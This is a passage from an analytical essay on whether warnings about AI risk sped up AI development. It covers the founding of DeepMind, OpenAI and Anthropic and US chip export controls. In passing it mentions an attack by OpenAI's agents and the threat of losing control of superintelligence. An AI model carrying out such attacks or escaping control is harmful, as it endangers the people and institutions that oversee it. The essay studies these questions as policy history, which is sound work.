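These cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these warnings because something important followed them. Nobody has counted the warnings that governments ignored. Still, the table suggests that a danger to the builder encourages restraint mainly when the public can see it. Parents could object to strontium in their children's teeth without understanding nuclear strategy. The danger of losing control of AI is still largely a prediction. The attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei is perhaps the closest equivalent to the Bikini test, but an official can dismiss such an incident as a security fault that engineers will fix.

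Being ahead in an arms race does not guarantee restraint. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in 1950 and still built the hydrogen bomb, because it expected the Soviet Union to catch up. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought the country could do without them. In this respect AI looks much more like the hydrogen bomb than like biological weapons. Warnings about superintelligence make AI harder to give up, because they describe a technology that no great power could safely do without.

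AI is somewhat easier to inspect than biological weapons because giant data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what the owners are training there. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why it is risky to rely on promises when the same laboratories and skills also have peaceful uses. AI also has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and it has far more customers.

The risk of a warning also depends on its audience. Lewis and colleagues argue that an easily discovered danger is fairly safe to discuss if the only likely wrongdoers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know about it already. Unsophisticated groups like al-Qaeda can learn much more from a warning. By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing would learn very little in 2026 from another general statement that AI is powerful. A new, specific warning about how a lead in AI might let a country find enemy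 submarines, for example, could still influence what they look for.

A warning can also do harm by spreading a dangerous idea early, even if others would eventually have had it. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, imagine a biological weapon design that others would discover in ten years. Over the next 30 years, publishing it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, increasing the danger from that design by half. They think it plausible that the scientists who raised the alarm about nuclear weapons in the 1940s sped up the arms race in a similar way. Among AI warnings, those made before governments and investors were paying attention are the most likely to have had this effect.

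AI development is funded differently from nuclear research in 1939. Szilard had to threaten the White House to get funds for his experiments, and there was no consumer market for atomic bombs. AI companies have their own customers and investors, so their work would continue even if the US government lost interest. A warning is therefore less likely to start an AI programme than it was to start a nuclear one, and a ban on AI would cost far more than giving up anthrax weapons did.

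Governments could also build nuclear weapons first and be careful afterwards. A country could keep thousands of them for decades without using one in war. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, whoever builds it will not get the chance to be careful afterwards.

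## Warnings and the founding of the leading AI companies

People who took early warnings about AI seriously helped found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics who argue that warnings backfire often cite this as evidence because it has already happened. Landau-Taylor calls the AI safety movement's record a series of "own goals" and compares the movement to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power plants.

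Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full message, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprints, Altman said that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few people took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing. Two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his peers for humanity's approaching end, and according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Even if Altman was teasing, his claims could be accurate, and other records bear on most of them.

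### DeepMind's first investor

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to TIME (2023), and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The investor Peter Thiel gave it money and paid for an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind, which Hassabis had founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Business Insider reports that Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party at Thiel's house by talking about chess and the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

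Hassabis said he had prepared for that meeting for a year, so he already wanted to build the company and was looking for money. Legg had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines for his doctorate. Yudkowsky's conference gave them access to one of the few rich people who would listen to them. Almost every other investor turned Hassabis down, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), which quotes him saying initial funding was "very hard" to find.

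Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. But nothing in these accounts suggests that a warning about danger persuaded Thiel to invest, and the same introduction could have happened at a conference of pure enthusiasts. Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the movement, a "critical early investor", but Tallinn says his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. DeepMind no longer depended on such investors after Google bought it in January 2014.

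### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had an "outsized" effect on discussion of AI, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico to find research that would maximise AI's benefits "while avoiding pitfalls" (Galef, *AI Conference*, 2015). Bostrom, Hassabis and Legg are on the attendee list (Future of Life Institute, *The Future of AI*, 2015). Landau-Taylor says that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, months before they co-founded OpenAI with others. Musk also gave the institute $10 million that year.

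This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show why they founded a company. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI produced better evidence, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it therefore "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through a non-profit and would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

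Altman was aware of the danger, since he began his email by asking whether anyone could prevent AI. He framed the issue as a competition because he thought restraint was hopeless. The email mentions Google, but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or the conference. In a comment on another copy of the collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, a reader says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015, but gives no source.

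A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory should "create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to everything. Emails that OpenAI published show that in November Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

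Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". His colleagues Greg Brockman and Sutskever recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk wanted OpenAI to hire the best people in the world and give them "a high sense of urgency".

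Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He had an interest in making the founding sound selfless, because he was accusing his former partners of betraying it. The jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*), so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the founding is right. But the emails, written years before the lawsuit, support his account of the fear of Google.

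Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's founders were worried about the wrong thing. In remarks reprinted by Quotewise, he says the problem was always that nobody knows how to build AI, not that "secret elites" might get it. He has a point about what the founders emphasized, but they did discuss the danger he had in mind. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk an essay arguing that OpenAI's plan to share its research could make the world less safe. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, "for recruitment purposes". So OpenAI's founders understood the objection but put off acting on it because they were competing for staff.

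### Anthropic and the companies before it

Anthropic has the clearest connection to the warnings, because people who believed them founded it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped run, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and he joined its board. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Landau-Taylor says they justified this with ideas from Yudkowsky's circle about alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its builders intend. Much of Anthropic's early money, $500 million, came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to effective altruism. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI safety.)

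By then, however, Anthropic's founders had already done much of their work on making AI more capable while at OpenAI. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a blog post by the effective altruist henryaj, highlights two contributions. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. The other was the discovery of scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and adjustable parts. These predictions made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

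According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the system safe. This applies to a company the argument that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. The lead did not give OpenAI much time. It offered GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta were soon asking for the resources to build something similar.

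Anthropic had a private version of Claude, its first chatbot, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic showed some restraint by holding Claude back, but this didn't stop OpenAI from starting a commercial rush.

Distrust has continued to produce new companies. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after a struggle for control, and by early 2023 he was planning another company to compete with it. In *AI #2*, the blogger thezvi begged him not to. Each new company gives its founders more say over AI but also adds to the competition that existing companies face.

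### Who saw it coming, and who is sorry

Landau-Taylor argues that this was foreseeable. He was active in Yudkowsky's community at the time and says many people there expected warnings to speed up the research. The leaders he questioned in 2013 already knew the arms-race objection. They also had the example of DeepMind, which by then was three years old and had funding from Thiel.

Knowing that a warning might inspire someone to try to build AI is different from knowing that they will succeed. In 2013, most computer scientists did not expect systems like GPT-3 within a decade. Still, if Landau-Taylor remembers correctly, the leaders gave him no answer to the objection, and he is right to hold that against them.

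He also says that leading members of the movement regret their role in launching the companies, but doesn't name any of these members. The closest match is a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quotes it under his name and that of his colleague Ben Pace. Habryka writes that the movement's ideas played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies, and that he would feel better about a world without them, though he is quite uncertain.

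Yudkowsky says he cried after OpenAI's creation, and has written that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", but he was grieving over a decision other people made. Musk complained in court that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, not that it had moved too fast. These statements show that some people close to the events believe the warnings did harm, but none of them expresses a founder's regret for having sped up AI.

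### How many years?

Habryka and Pace say in their comment that the movement had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning the time until powerful AI arrives. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, reportedly thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described Nielsen's view in a 2021 interview. Berger didn't say Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had not grappled with the possibility.

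Hao's reporting is the best support for this view. After GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague project. If even Google hesitated after seeing GPT-3, the industry might have taken several more years to produce something like ChatGPT without OpenAI.

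However, the warnings may be responsible for only part of OpenAI's effect on AI. Hao also attributes OpenAI's rise to its billionaire backing and Altman's talent for raising money, and an ambitious investor in 2015 had other reasons to start an AI company. Suppose OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by three years, and there was a 50 per cent chance that nobody would have founded it without the warnings. Through OpenAI, the warnings would then have brought powerful AI forward by an expected year and a half.

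The industry also seems to have been in a hurry already. In February 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying the researchers he wanted. One was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. That September Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Companies investing on this scale would probably soon have discovered what large language models could do.

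A later start might also have meant faster progress afterwards, because computing would have been cheaper. Suppose a dangerous system needs about 4,000 times as much computing as the first large language model, which is 12 doublings. If companies double their spending on each new model every year and the price of computing halves every two years, the computing used for the best model doubles one and a half times a year, and the dangerous system arrives after eight years. If companies instead start three years later with the same initial budget, cheaper chips let them begin one and a half doublings ahead. The remaining ten and a half doublings take seven years, so the system arrives in year ten. Starting three years later therefore delays the dangerous system by only two years, and people have one year less to study large models before it arrives.

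These numbers are invented and leave out some important factors. Richer companies might have made up for lost time by spending more from the start, which would shrink the delay further. But AI companies' orders helped pay for better chips, so without those orders chips might have improved more slowly.

Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks this effect was real. He guesses that it outweighed all the extra safety research that people would have done directly if AI had progressed more slowly in OpenAI's early years. But he doesn't think it justified the hurry, because faster progress also gave the safety community less time to grow, and he considers harms like this larger. He concludes that OpenAI sped up AI meaningfully and did not take the harm seriously enough, but that critics on LessWrong greatly exaggerate it. He is partly judging his own work, though he does criticize his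 former employer.

Warnings of AI's power may have sped up its development by a year or two, which fits the evidence better than no speedup or a decade's. They probably sped up the arrival of the first popular chatbot more than they will speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

### Founders and recruits

Warnings inspired the companies' founders and also helped them hire people. In his draft of OpenAI's announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers, but hoped that the goal would matter most "to the best in the field". On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He reported that his recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission wasn't enough by itself, though, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each.

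According to Landau-Taylor, from 2015 to 2022 effective altruists invited the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences, and the movement inspired and sometimes trained a substantial fraction of the companies' best researchers.

When a warning persuaded a physicist or a philosophy student to take up AI, the field gained a person it might never have had. By contrast, OpenAI's hiring from Google made the race closer but did not add anyone to the field. Warnings could have added many people even if somebody would have founded the same companies anyway, and they continued to add people long after the founding, because every company needs new staff.

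Many of these recruits came to work on safety, and defenders of the movement can say that the warnings were meant to achieve this. If Google and Facebook had built the same systems a little later with nobody on staff who feared losing control of them, the world might be worse off. Anthropic in particular has done a lot of research into what goes on inside AI models. However, companies would have done some safety work without the warnings, because customers want a chatbot that does what they ask. Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, adds that interest in funding AI safety depends on progress in AI, because without progress few people would care.

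His point makes it harder to count safety research as a benefit of the early warnings. Some current research fixes problems in systems that the same people helped bring about sooner. That research has lasting value if its methods also work on more powerful AI, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

### What this says about governments

Musk testified that he also spoke to President Obama about the risks of AI, but that at the time AI "was not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Obama did not start an AI programme, as far as the testimony shows, and Musk then helped start an AI company.

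Landau-Taylor expects legislators to react as the "tech magnates" did, but a warning is far more likely to produce a company than a government programme. Thousands of people heard the early warnings and most built nothing, but a few rich or determined listeners were enough to start the companies. Thiel could invest $2.25 million after a conversation about chess, and Musk could donate $38 million over a few years without asking anyone's permission. A government has to persuade many people before it spends large sums, and only a few governments could afford to compete. The founding of these companies shows how the most excitable listeners respond to a warning, which may be a poor guide to how a whole government will respond.

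However, a defence official who believes the warnings could use the reasoning in Altman's email of May 2015 by replacing "Google" with "China". The argument would then be that nobody can stop AI, so somebody better than China should build it first.

Cowen suggests that warnings can also influence a government without changing any official's mind. He compares this to party politics, where any mention of Social Security helps the Democrats, even when a Republican has the better argument, because voters trust Democrats with the issue. In Washington, he thinks, the national security establishment "owns" both existential risk and threats from foreign powers. The more people talk about doomsday, the more AI becomes a national security matter, whatever the speakers wanted. So he calls the people who issue the warnings "the greatest accelerationists". He gives no examples of security officials gaining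 control of AI in this way, and their influence could also lead to secrecy and export controls instead of faster research.

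## What drove US policy towards dominance from 2017 to mid-2026

Cowen's idea that talk of doomsday hands AI to the national security establishment seems to fit one major American policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, and one of the officials who did the preparatory work had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. But politicians and companies had been calling for an American lead over China since 2017, and many of them showed no interest in superintelligence.

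### China's plan and the first sales pitches

In 2017 China's State Council announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. A sponsored article in The Atlantic, under the names of the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, called the contest at least as important as the space race.

According to a New Yorker investigation that Futurism summarises, Altman began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that Altman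 was using the claim as a sales pitch.

Two years earlier, Altman had used almost the same phrase in his email to Musk to describe the laboratory he wanted to start himself. Warnings had helped to make AGI a subject that someone seeking funding could raise with a spy agency. But the officials checked his claim and rejected it, and nothing in these reports suggests that they gave him the money.

Executives at other companies talked about China without mentioning AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying about the misuse of Facebook users' data and had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

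Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing doesn't prove lobbying caused the increase, since generals had their own reasons to worry about China. But contractors would have lobbied for a bigger budget whether or not anyone had warned about superintelligence.

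The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, included both campaigners and contractors. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. Jason Matheny, the official who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was also a member. In its 2021 report, the commission recommended both acceleration and containment, with the Pentagon spending five times as much on AI and the government tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024, a different commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme.

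### The chip controls

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that warnings about AI drove US policy towards dominance. According to the article, longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, had quietly pressed the White House for years to get tougher on China because they feared what authoritarian governments would do with advanced AI.

The careers of the people involved give this some support. Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China policy based on interviews with officials, describes how Matheny and Tarun Chhabra moved to the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had received money from Karnofsky's old foundation, Open Philanthropy. Chris McGuire, who had directed research for the National Security Commission on AI, joined them. By summer 2021 they had an internal strategy paper.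 Biden officials told Chivvis that restrictions on technology were essential for winning the race to AGI.

The team assumed that AI's capabilities grow exponentially with the computing power used to train it. A small early restriction could therefore make a large difference later, so they wanted to act fast.

Ben Buchanan, another member of the team, plays down the role of AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" to be good policy, and that officials justified them by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking. The official documents support his account. In its announcement on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, described the chips as "used in military applications". Three weeks earlier, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022)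 had listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing as technologies that drive economic growth and military modernisation.

However, officials often justify a policy with the reasons most likely to persuade their colleagues, which may not be the reasons that led them to it. Buchanan admits that he arrived in 2021 with beliefs about AI that he "couldn't prove to anyone". By his own account, technical results convinced him of AI's power between 2018 and 2020, when Amodei and his colleagues published their scaling laws and OpenAI released GPT-3. Warnings contributed indirectly, because they helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, which produced those results.

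Officials also wanted a larger lead because they believed computing power was important. The United States had traditionally tried to keep rivals a couple of generations behind in chips, but Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated his phrase when it explained the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The reason, according to Chivvis, is that China could connect many older chips to match the computing power of fewer new ones. A fixed lead in chip quality would then no longer guarantee a lead in AI.

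Rivalry with China also mattered. The Pentagon feared that the Chinese armed forces were catching up, and The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) says Republicans in Congress wanted even tougher controls. A plan was ready by late 2021, but officials argued over it for most of 2022. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan that August, China fired missiles over the island. One official told Chivvis that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

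Commercial interest can't explain the controls, because the companies with the most to lose fought them. An official accused Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, of a "scorched-earth campaign" against them. The Treasury also objected, because its officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology.

Without Matheny, Chhabra and their colleagues, the United States would probably still have restricted chip sales to China eventually. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. According to Lawfare, it still licensed some older products, whereas Biden's officials intended to refuse licences by default. But few other people would have thought of limiting a whole country's computing power while most of the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. ChatGPT came out less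 than two months after the controls and would have given others the idea. On that reasoning, people who took AI's power seriously early brought the controls forward by perhaps a year or two and made them broader.

### Fear of coming second

After ChatGPT's release, senior officials began to worry more openly about AGI. Transformer says many people in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. After leaving office, Buchanan said the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after its term, according to an excerpt from his Ezra Klein interview, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*.

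The Biden administration tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and restricted American investment in Chinese AI. In its last days, it issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide. Gregory Allen called the rule Biden's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022 in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). A former official compared the rule's aim to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

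These officials nearly fit the third premise's description, since they believed in AI's power and concluded that their country must lead. But they didn't entirely ignore the danger, because Biden also ordered AI companies to report on the safety of their systems. And they tried to preserve the lead mostly through containment.

Buchanan says America's advantage in computing power "buys us time", which sounds like Amodei's argument for a lead. But Buchanan wants to use the time mainly to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He points out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany learned to use it better. A lead that campaigners defend as time for safety work can therefore be used for military adoption instead, depending on who is in office.

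Technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation at home. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

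Safety campaigners' warnings led to SB 1047, which they backed, and the bill's opponents responded by citing competition with China. In this case, the warnings did lead to more talk of a race. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind about how powerful AI will be. But Zuckerberg had made the same argument about facial recognition in 2018, so companies would probably have used it against any rule they disliked, even one unrelated to superintelligence.

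### Dominance without AGI

Days before Trump's second inauguration, Altman appealed to Trump's love of a big story by telling him on the phone that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to The Japan Times (2025). This claim about AI's power served a business purpose, because Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI plans.

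On his first day in office Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in [AI]." The plan's reason is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A government can believe this without expecting superintelligence, and might believe the same about telephone networks.

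The demand for US dominance in AI does not depend on believing the warnings about AI's power. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, wanted dominance but rejected one of the warnings' main claims, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, also wanted dominance, and defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

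Two advisers don't account for a whole administration, and Trump may have believed Altman. The advisers also took office after years of talk about an AI race, some of it from people who did expect AGI. But Zuckerberg and the defence contractors had demanded American leadership before most of that talk began. A president who promised dominance in energy and trade probably would not have accepted second place in AI, even if nobody had ever warned about superintelligence.

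The warnings seem to have added a reason for containment, because selling a rival the chips it needs to reach AGI is reckless if the first country to get there will dominate the world. For those who see AI as an industry like any other, refusing to sell means losing a customer. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, which is close to what the Treasury had said under Biden. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved customers in China. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and models.

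This fits poorly with the simplest version of the backfire argument. The administration that took AGI more seriously restricted its rival and asked US companies for safety reports, while the one whose advisers doubted AGI removed the reporting rules and allowed more chip sales.

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, fits the backfire argument better. When he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Alignment is a term used by safety researchers, so Hegseth, or whoever drafted the order, had evidently heard of the danger claim and judged it less important than speed. He may have meant only that the Pentagon's AI tools would sometimes misbehave, which is a much smaller danger than losing control of a superintelligence.

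### What the measures did

The table separates the effects of the main measures on American and Chinese work.

| Measure | Did it speed up US work? | Did it slow Chinese work? | Did China invest more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI spending, 2021–24 | In military use; requests rose by about $1 billion | No | Unclear |
| CHIPS Act, August 2022 | Little so far in AI; $52.7 billion, mostly for chip factories | No | Unclear |
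| Chip controls, October 2022 onwards | Perhaps slightly | Yes, but with large gaps | Yes, in making chips |
| Worldwide chip rule, January 2025 | No | Barely, since Trump's officials dropped it within months | Unclear |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Probably, by an unknown amount | No | Unclear |

Government money has done little to speed up the most advanced American AI. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was about a seventh of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The CHIPS Act involved much more money, and Biden's officials saw it as a complement to the export controls. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls, said they impeded China, while the act would "make us run faster". But Buchanan says the act was "not an AGI-focused policy at all", and new chip factories take years to build.

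Deregulation could matter more, because it affects the companies that develop AI, but the United States had few binding rules on advanced AI to remove. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules safety campaigners want would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. If that is right, blocking those rules hardly sped American companies up.

Export controls may also have helped American laboratories by leaving more chips for them to buy. Chivvis notes that other customers' demand for advanced chips exceeded what the industry could make. During a shortage, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company is likely to go to an American one. Containment can then speed up AI development a little, although for some time Nvidia made weaker chips for China, which used some of the same factory capacity.

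The controls also "impose significant costs on domestic firms" that make the protected technology, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study quoted in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*. Steinfeld (2025) argues in *Chips, China, and Choke Points* that American chip policy is counterproductive in many ways and could devastate the domestic industry. That is hard to believe of chip designers, given Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $96 billion in mid-2026, but the makers of chipmaking equipment depend more on Chinese customers.

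China's chip industry has suffered. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports that the controls left Chinese factories short of equipment and limited their output of usable chips. In December 2024, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put China's best chips about five years behind the leading ones. McGuire also sees signs that the controls are working, and argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. He helped design the controls, so he has a reason to think well of them, but he also knows the details better than most critics.

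The controls on chipmaking equipment were much leakier. Buchanan's interviewer pointed out that equipment exports doubled after the controls began. The rules covered particular companies and factories, so a supplier barred from selling to one factory might be free to sell to another across the street. Buchanan agrees that a blanket ban would have been more aggressive, and wishes the administration had done more, sooner.

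A five-year gap in chips has also produced a gap in AI of only six to seven months, by ChinaTalk's estimate. One reason is that Chinese laboratories can learn from American models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release helped by proving the method worked. They also cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller still, or China might have been ahead.

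China has responded by spending more on its chip industry. Its first state investment fund for chips had about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second had about 204 billion in 2019, and the third, set up in 2024, has 344 billion, or about $47 billion. The controls probably contributed to the latest increase, but the second fund was already larger than the first before the controls existed. China also retaliated by restricting American access to critical minerals and rare earths, and The Wire China describes the exchange as a cycle of tit for tat.

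### A race that people talk into existence

Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that merely talking about a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk had a real basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

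In his later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh attacks the story that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, which he thinks could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he also calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage.

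Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create a security dilemma where none existed, because each country mistakes the other's defensive spending for a threat and spends more in response.

China's published plans suggest that this has not happened with AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout the economy, and its most urgent aims are growth and coping with an ageing population. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit it to a particular approach. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project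 to build AGI would require.

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said so, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including from its IPO.

China's emphasis on practical uses of AI probably came before the US export controls, and the shortage of chips then reinforced it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier, before the controls. Supporters of the controls could still take some credit for China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to rely entirely on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less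 capital. If so, China may be concentrating on practical uses partly because the United States has made it too difficult to rely on computing power.

Transformer's article and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* are not independent, because the article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. However, their reading of the Chinese documents is easy to check and agrees with what Rendall and colleagues found. Neither of the two sources can rule out a secret change in Beijing's plans.

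People who think the rivalry is real have a better reply than pointing to secret projects, which is that a Chinese plan to put AI into every factory is no evidence that China has stopped competing. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, distinguishes between the races to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them in the economy and national security. If Buchanan is right about tanks, concentrating on use might even be the better strategy. The United States therefore has good reason to care about adopting AI well, but this does little to justify hurrying towards superintelligence.

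Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent a conflict. He said this could work even with very powerful AI.

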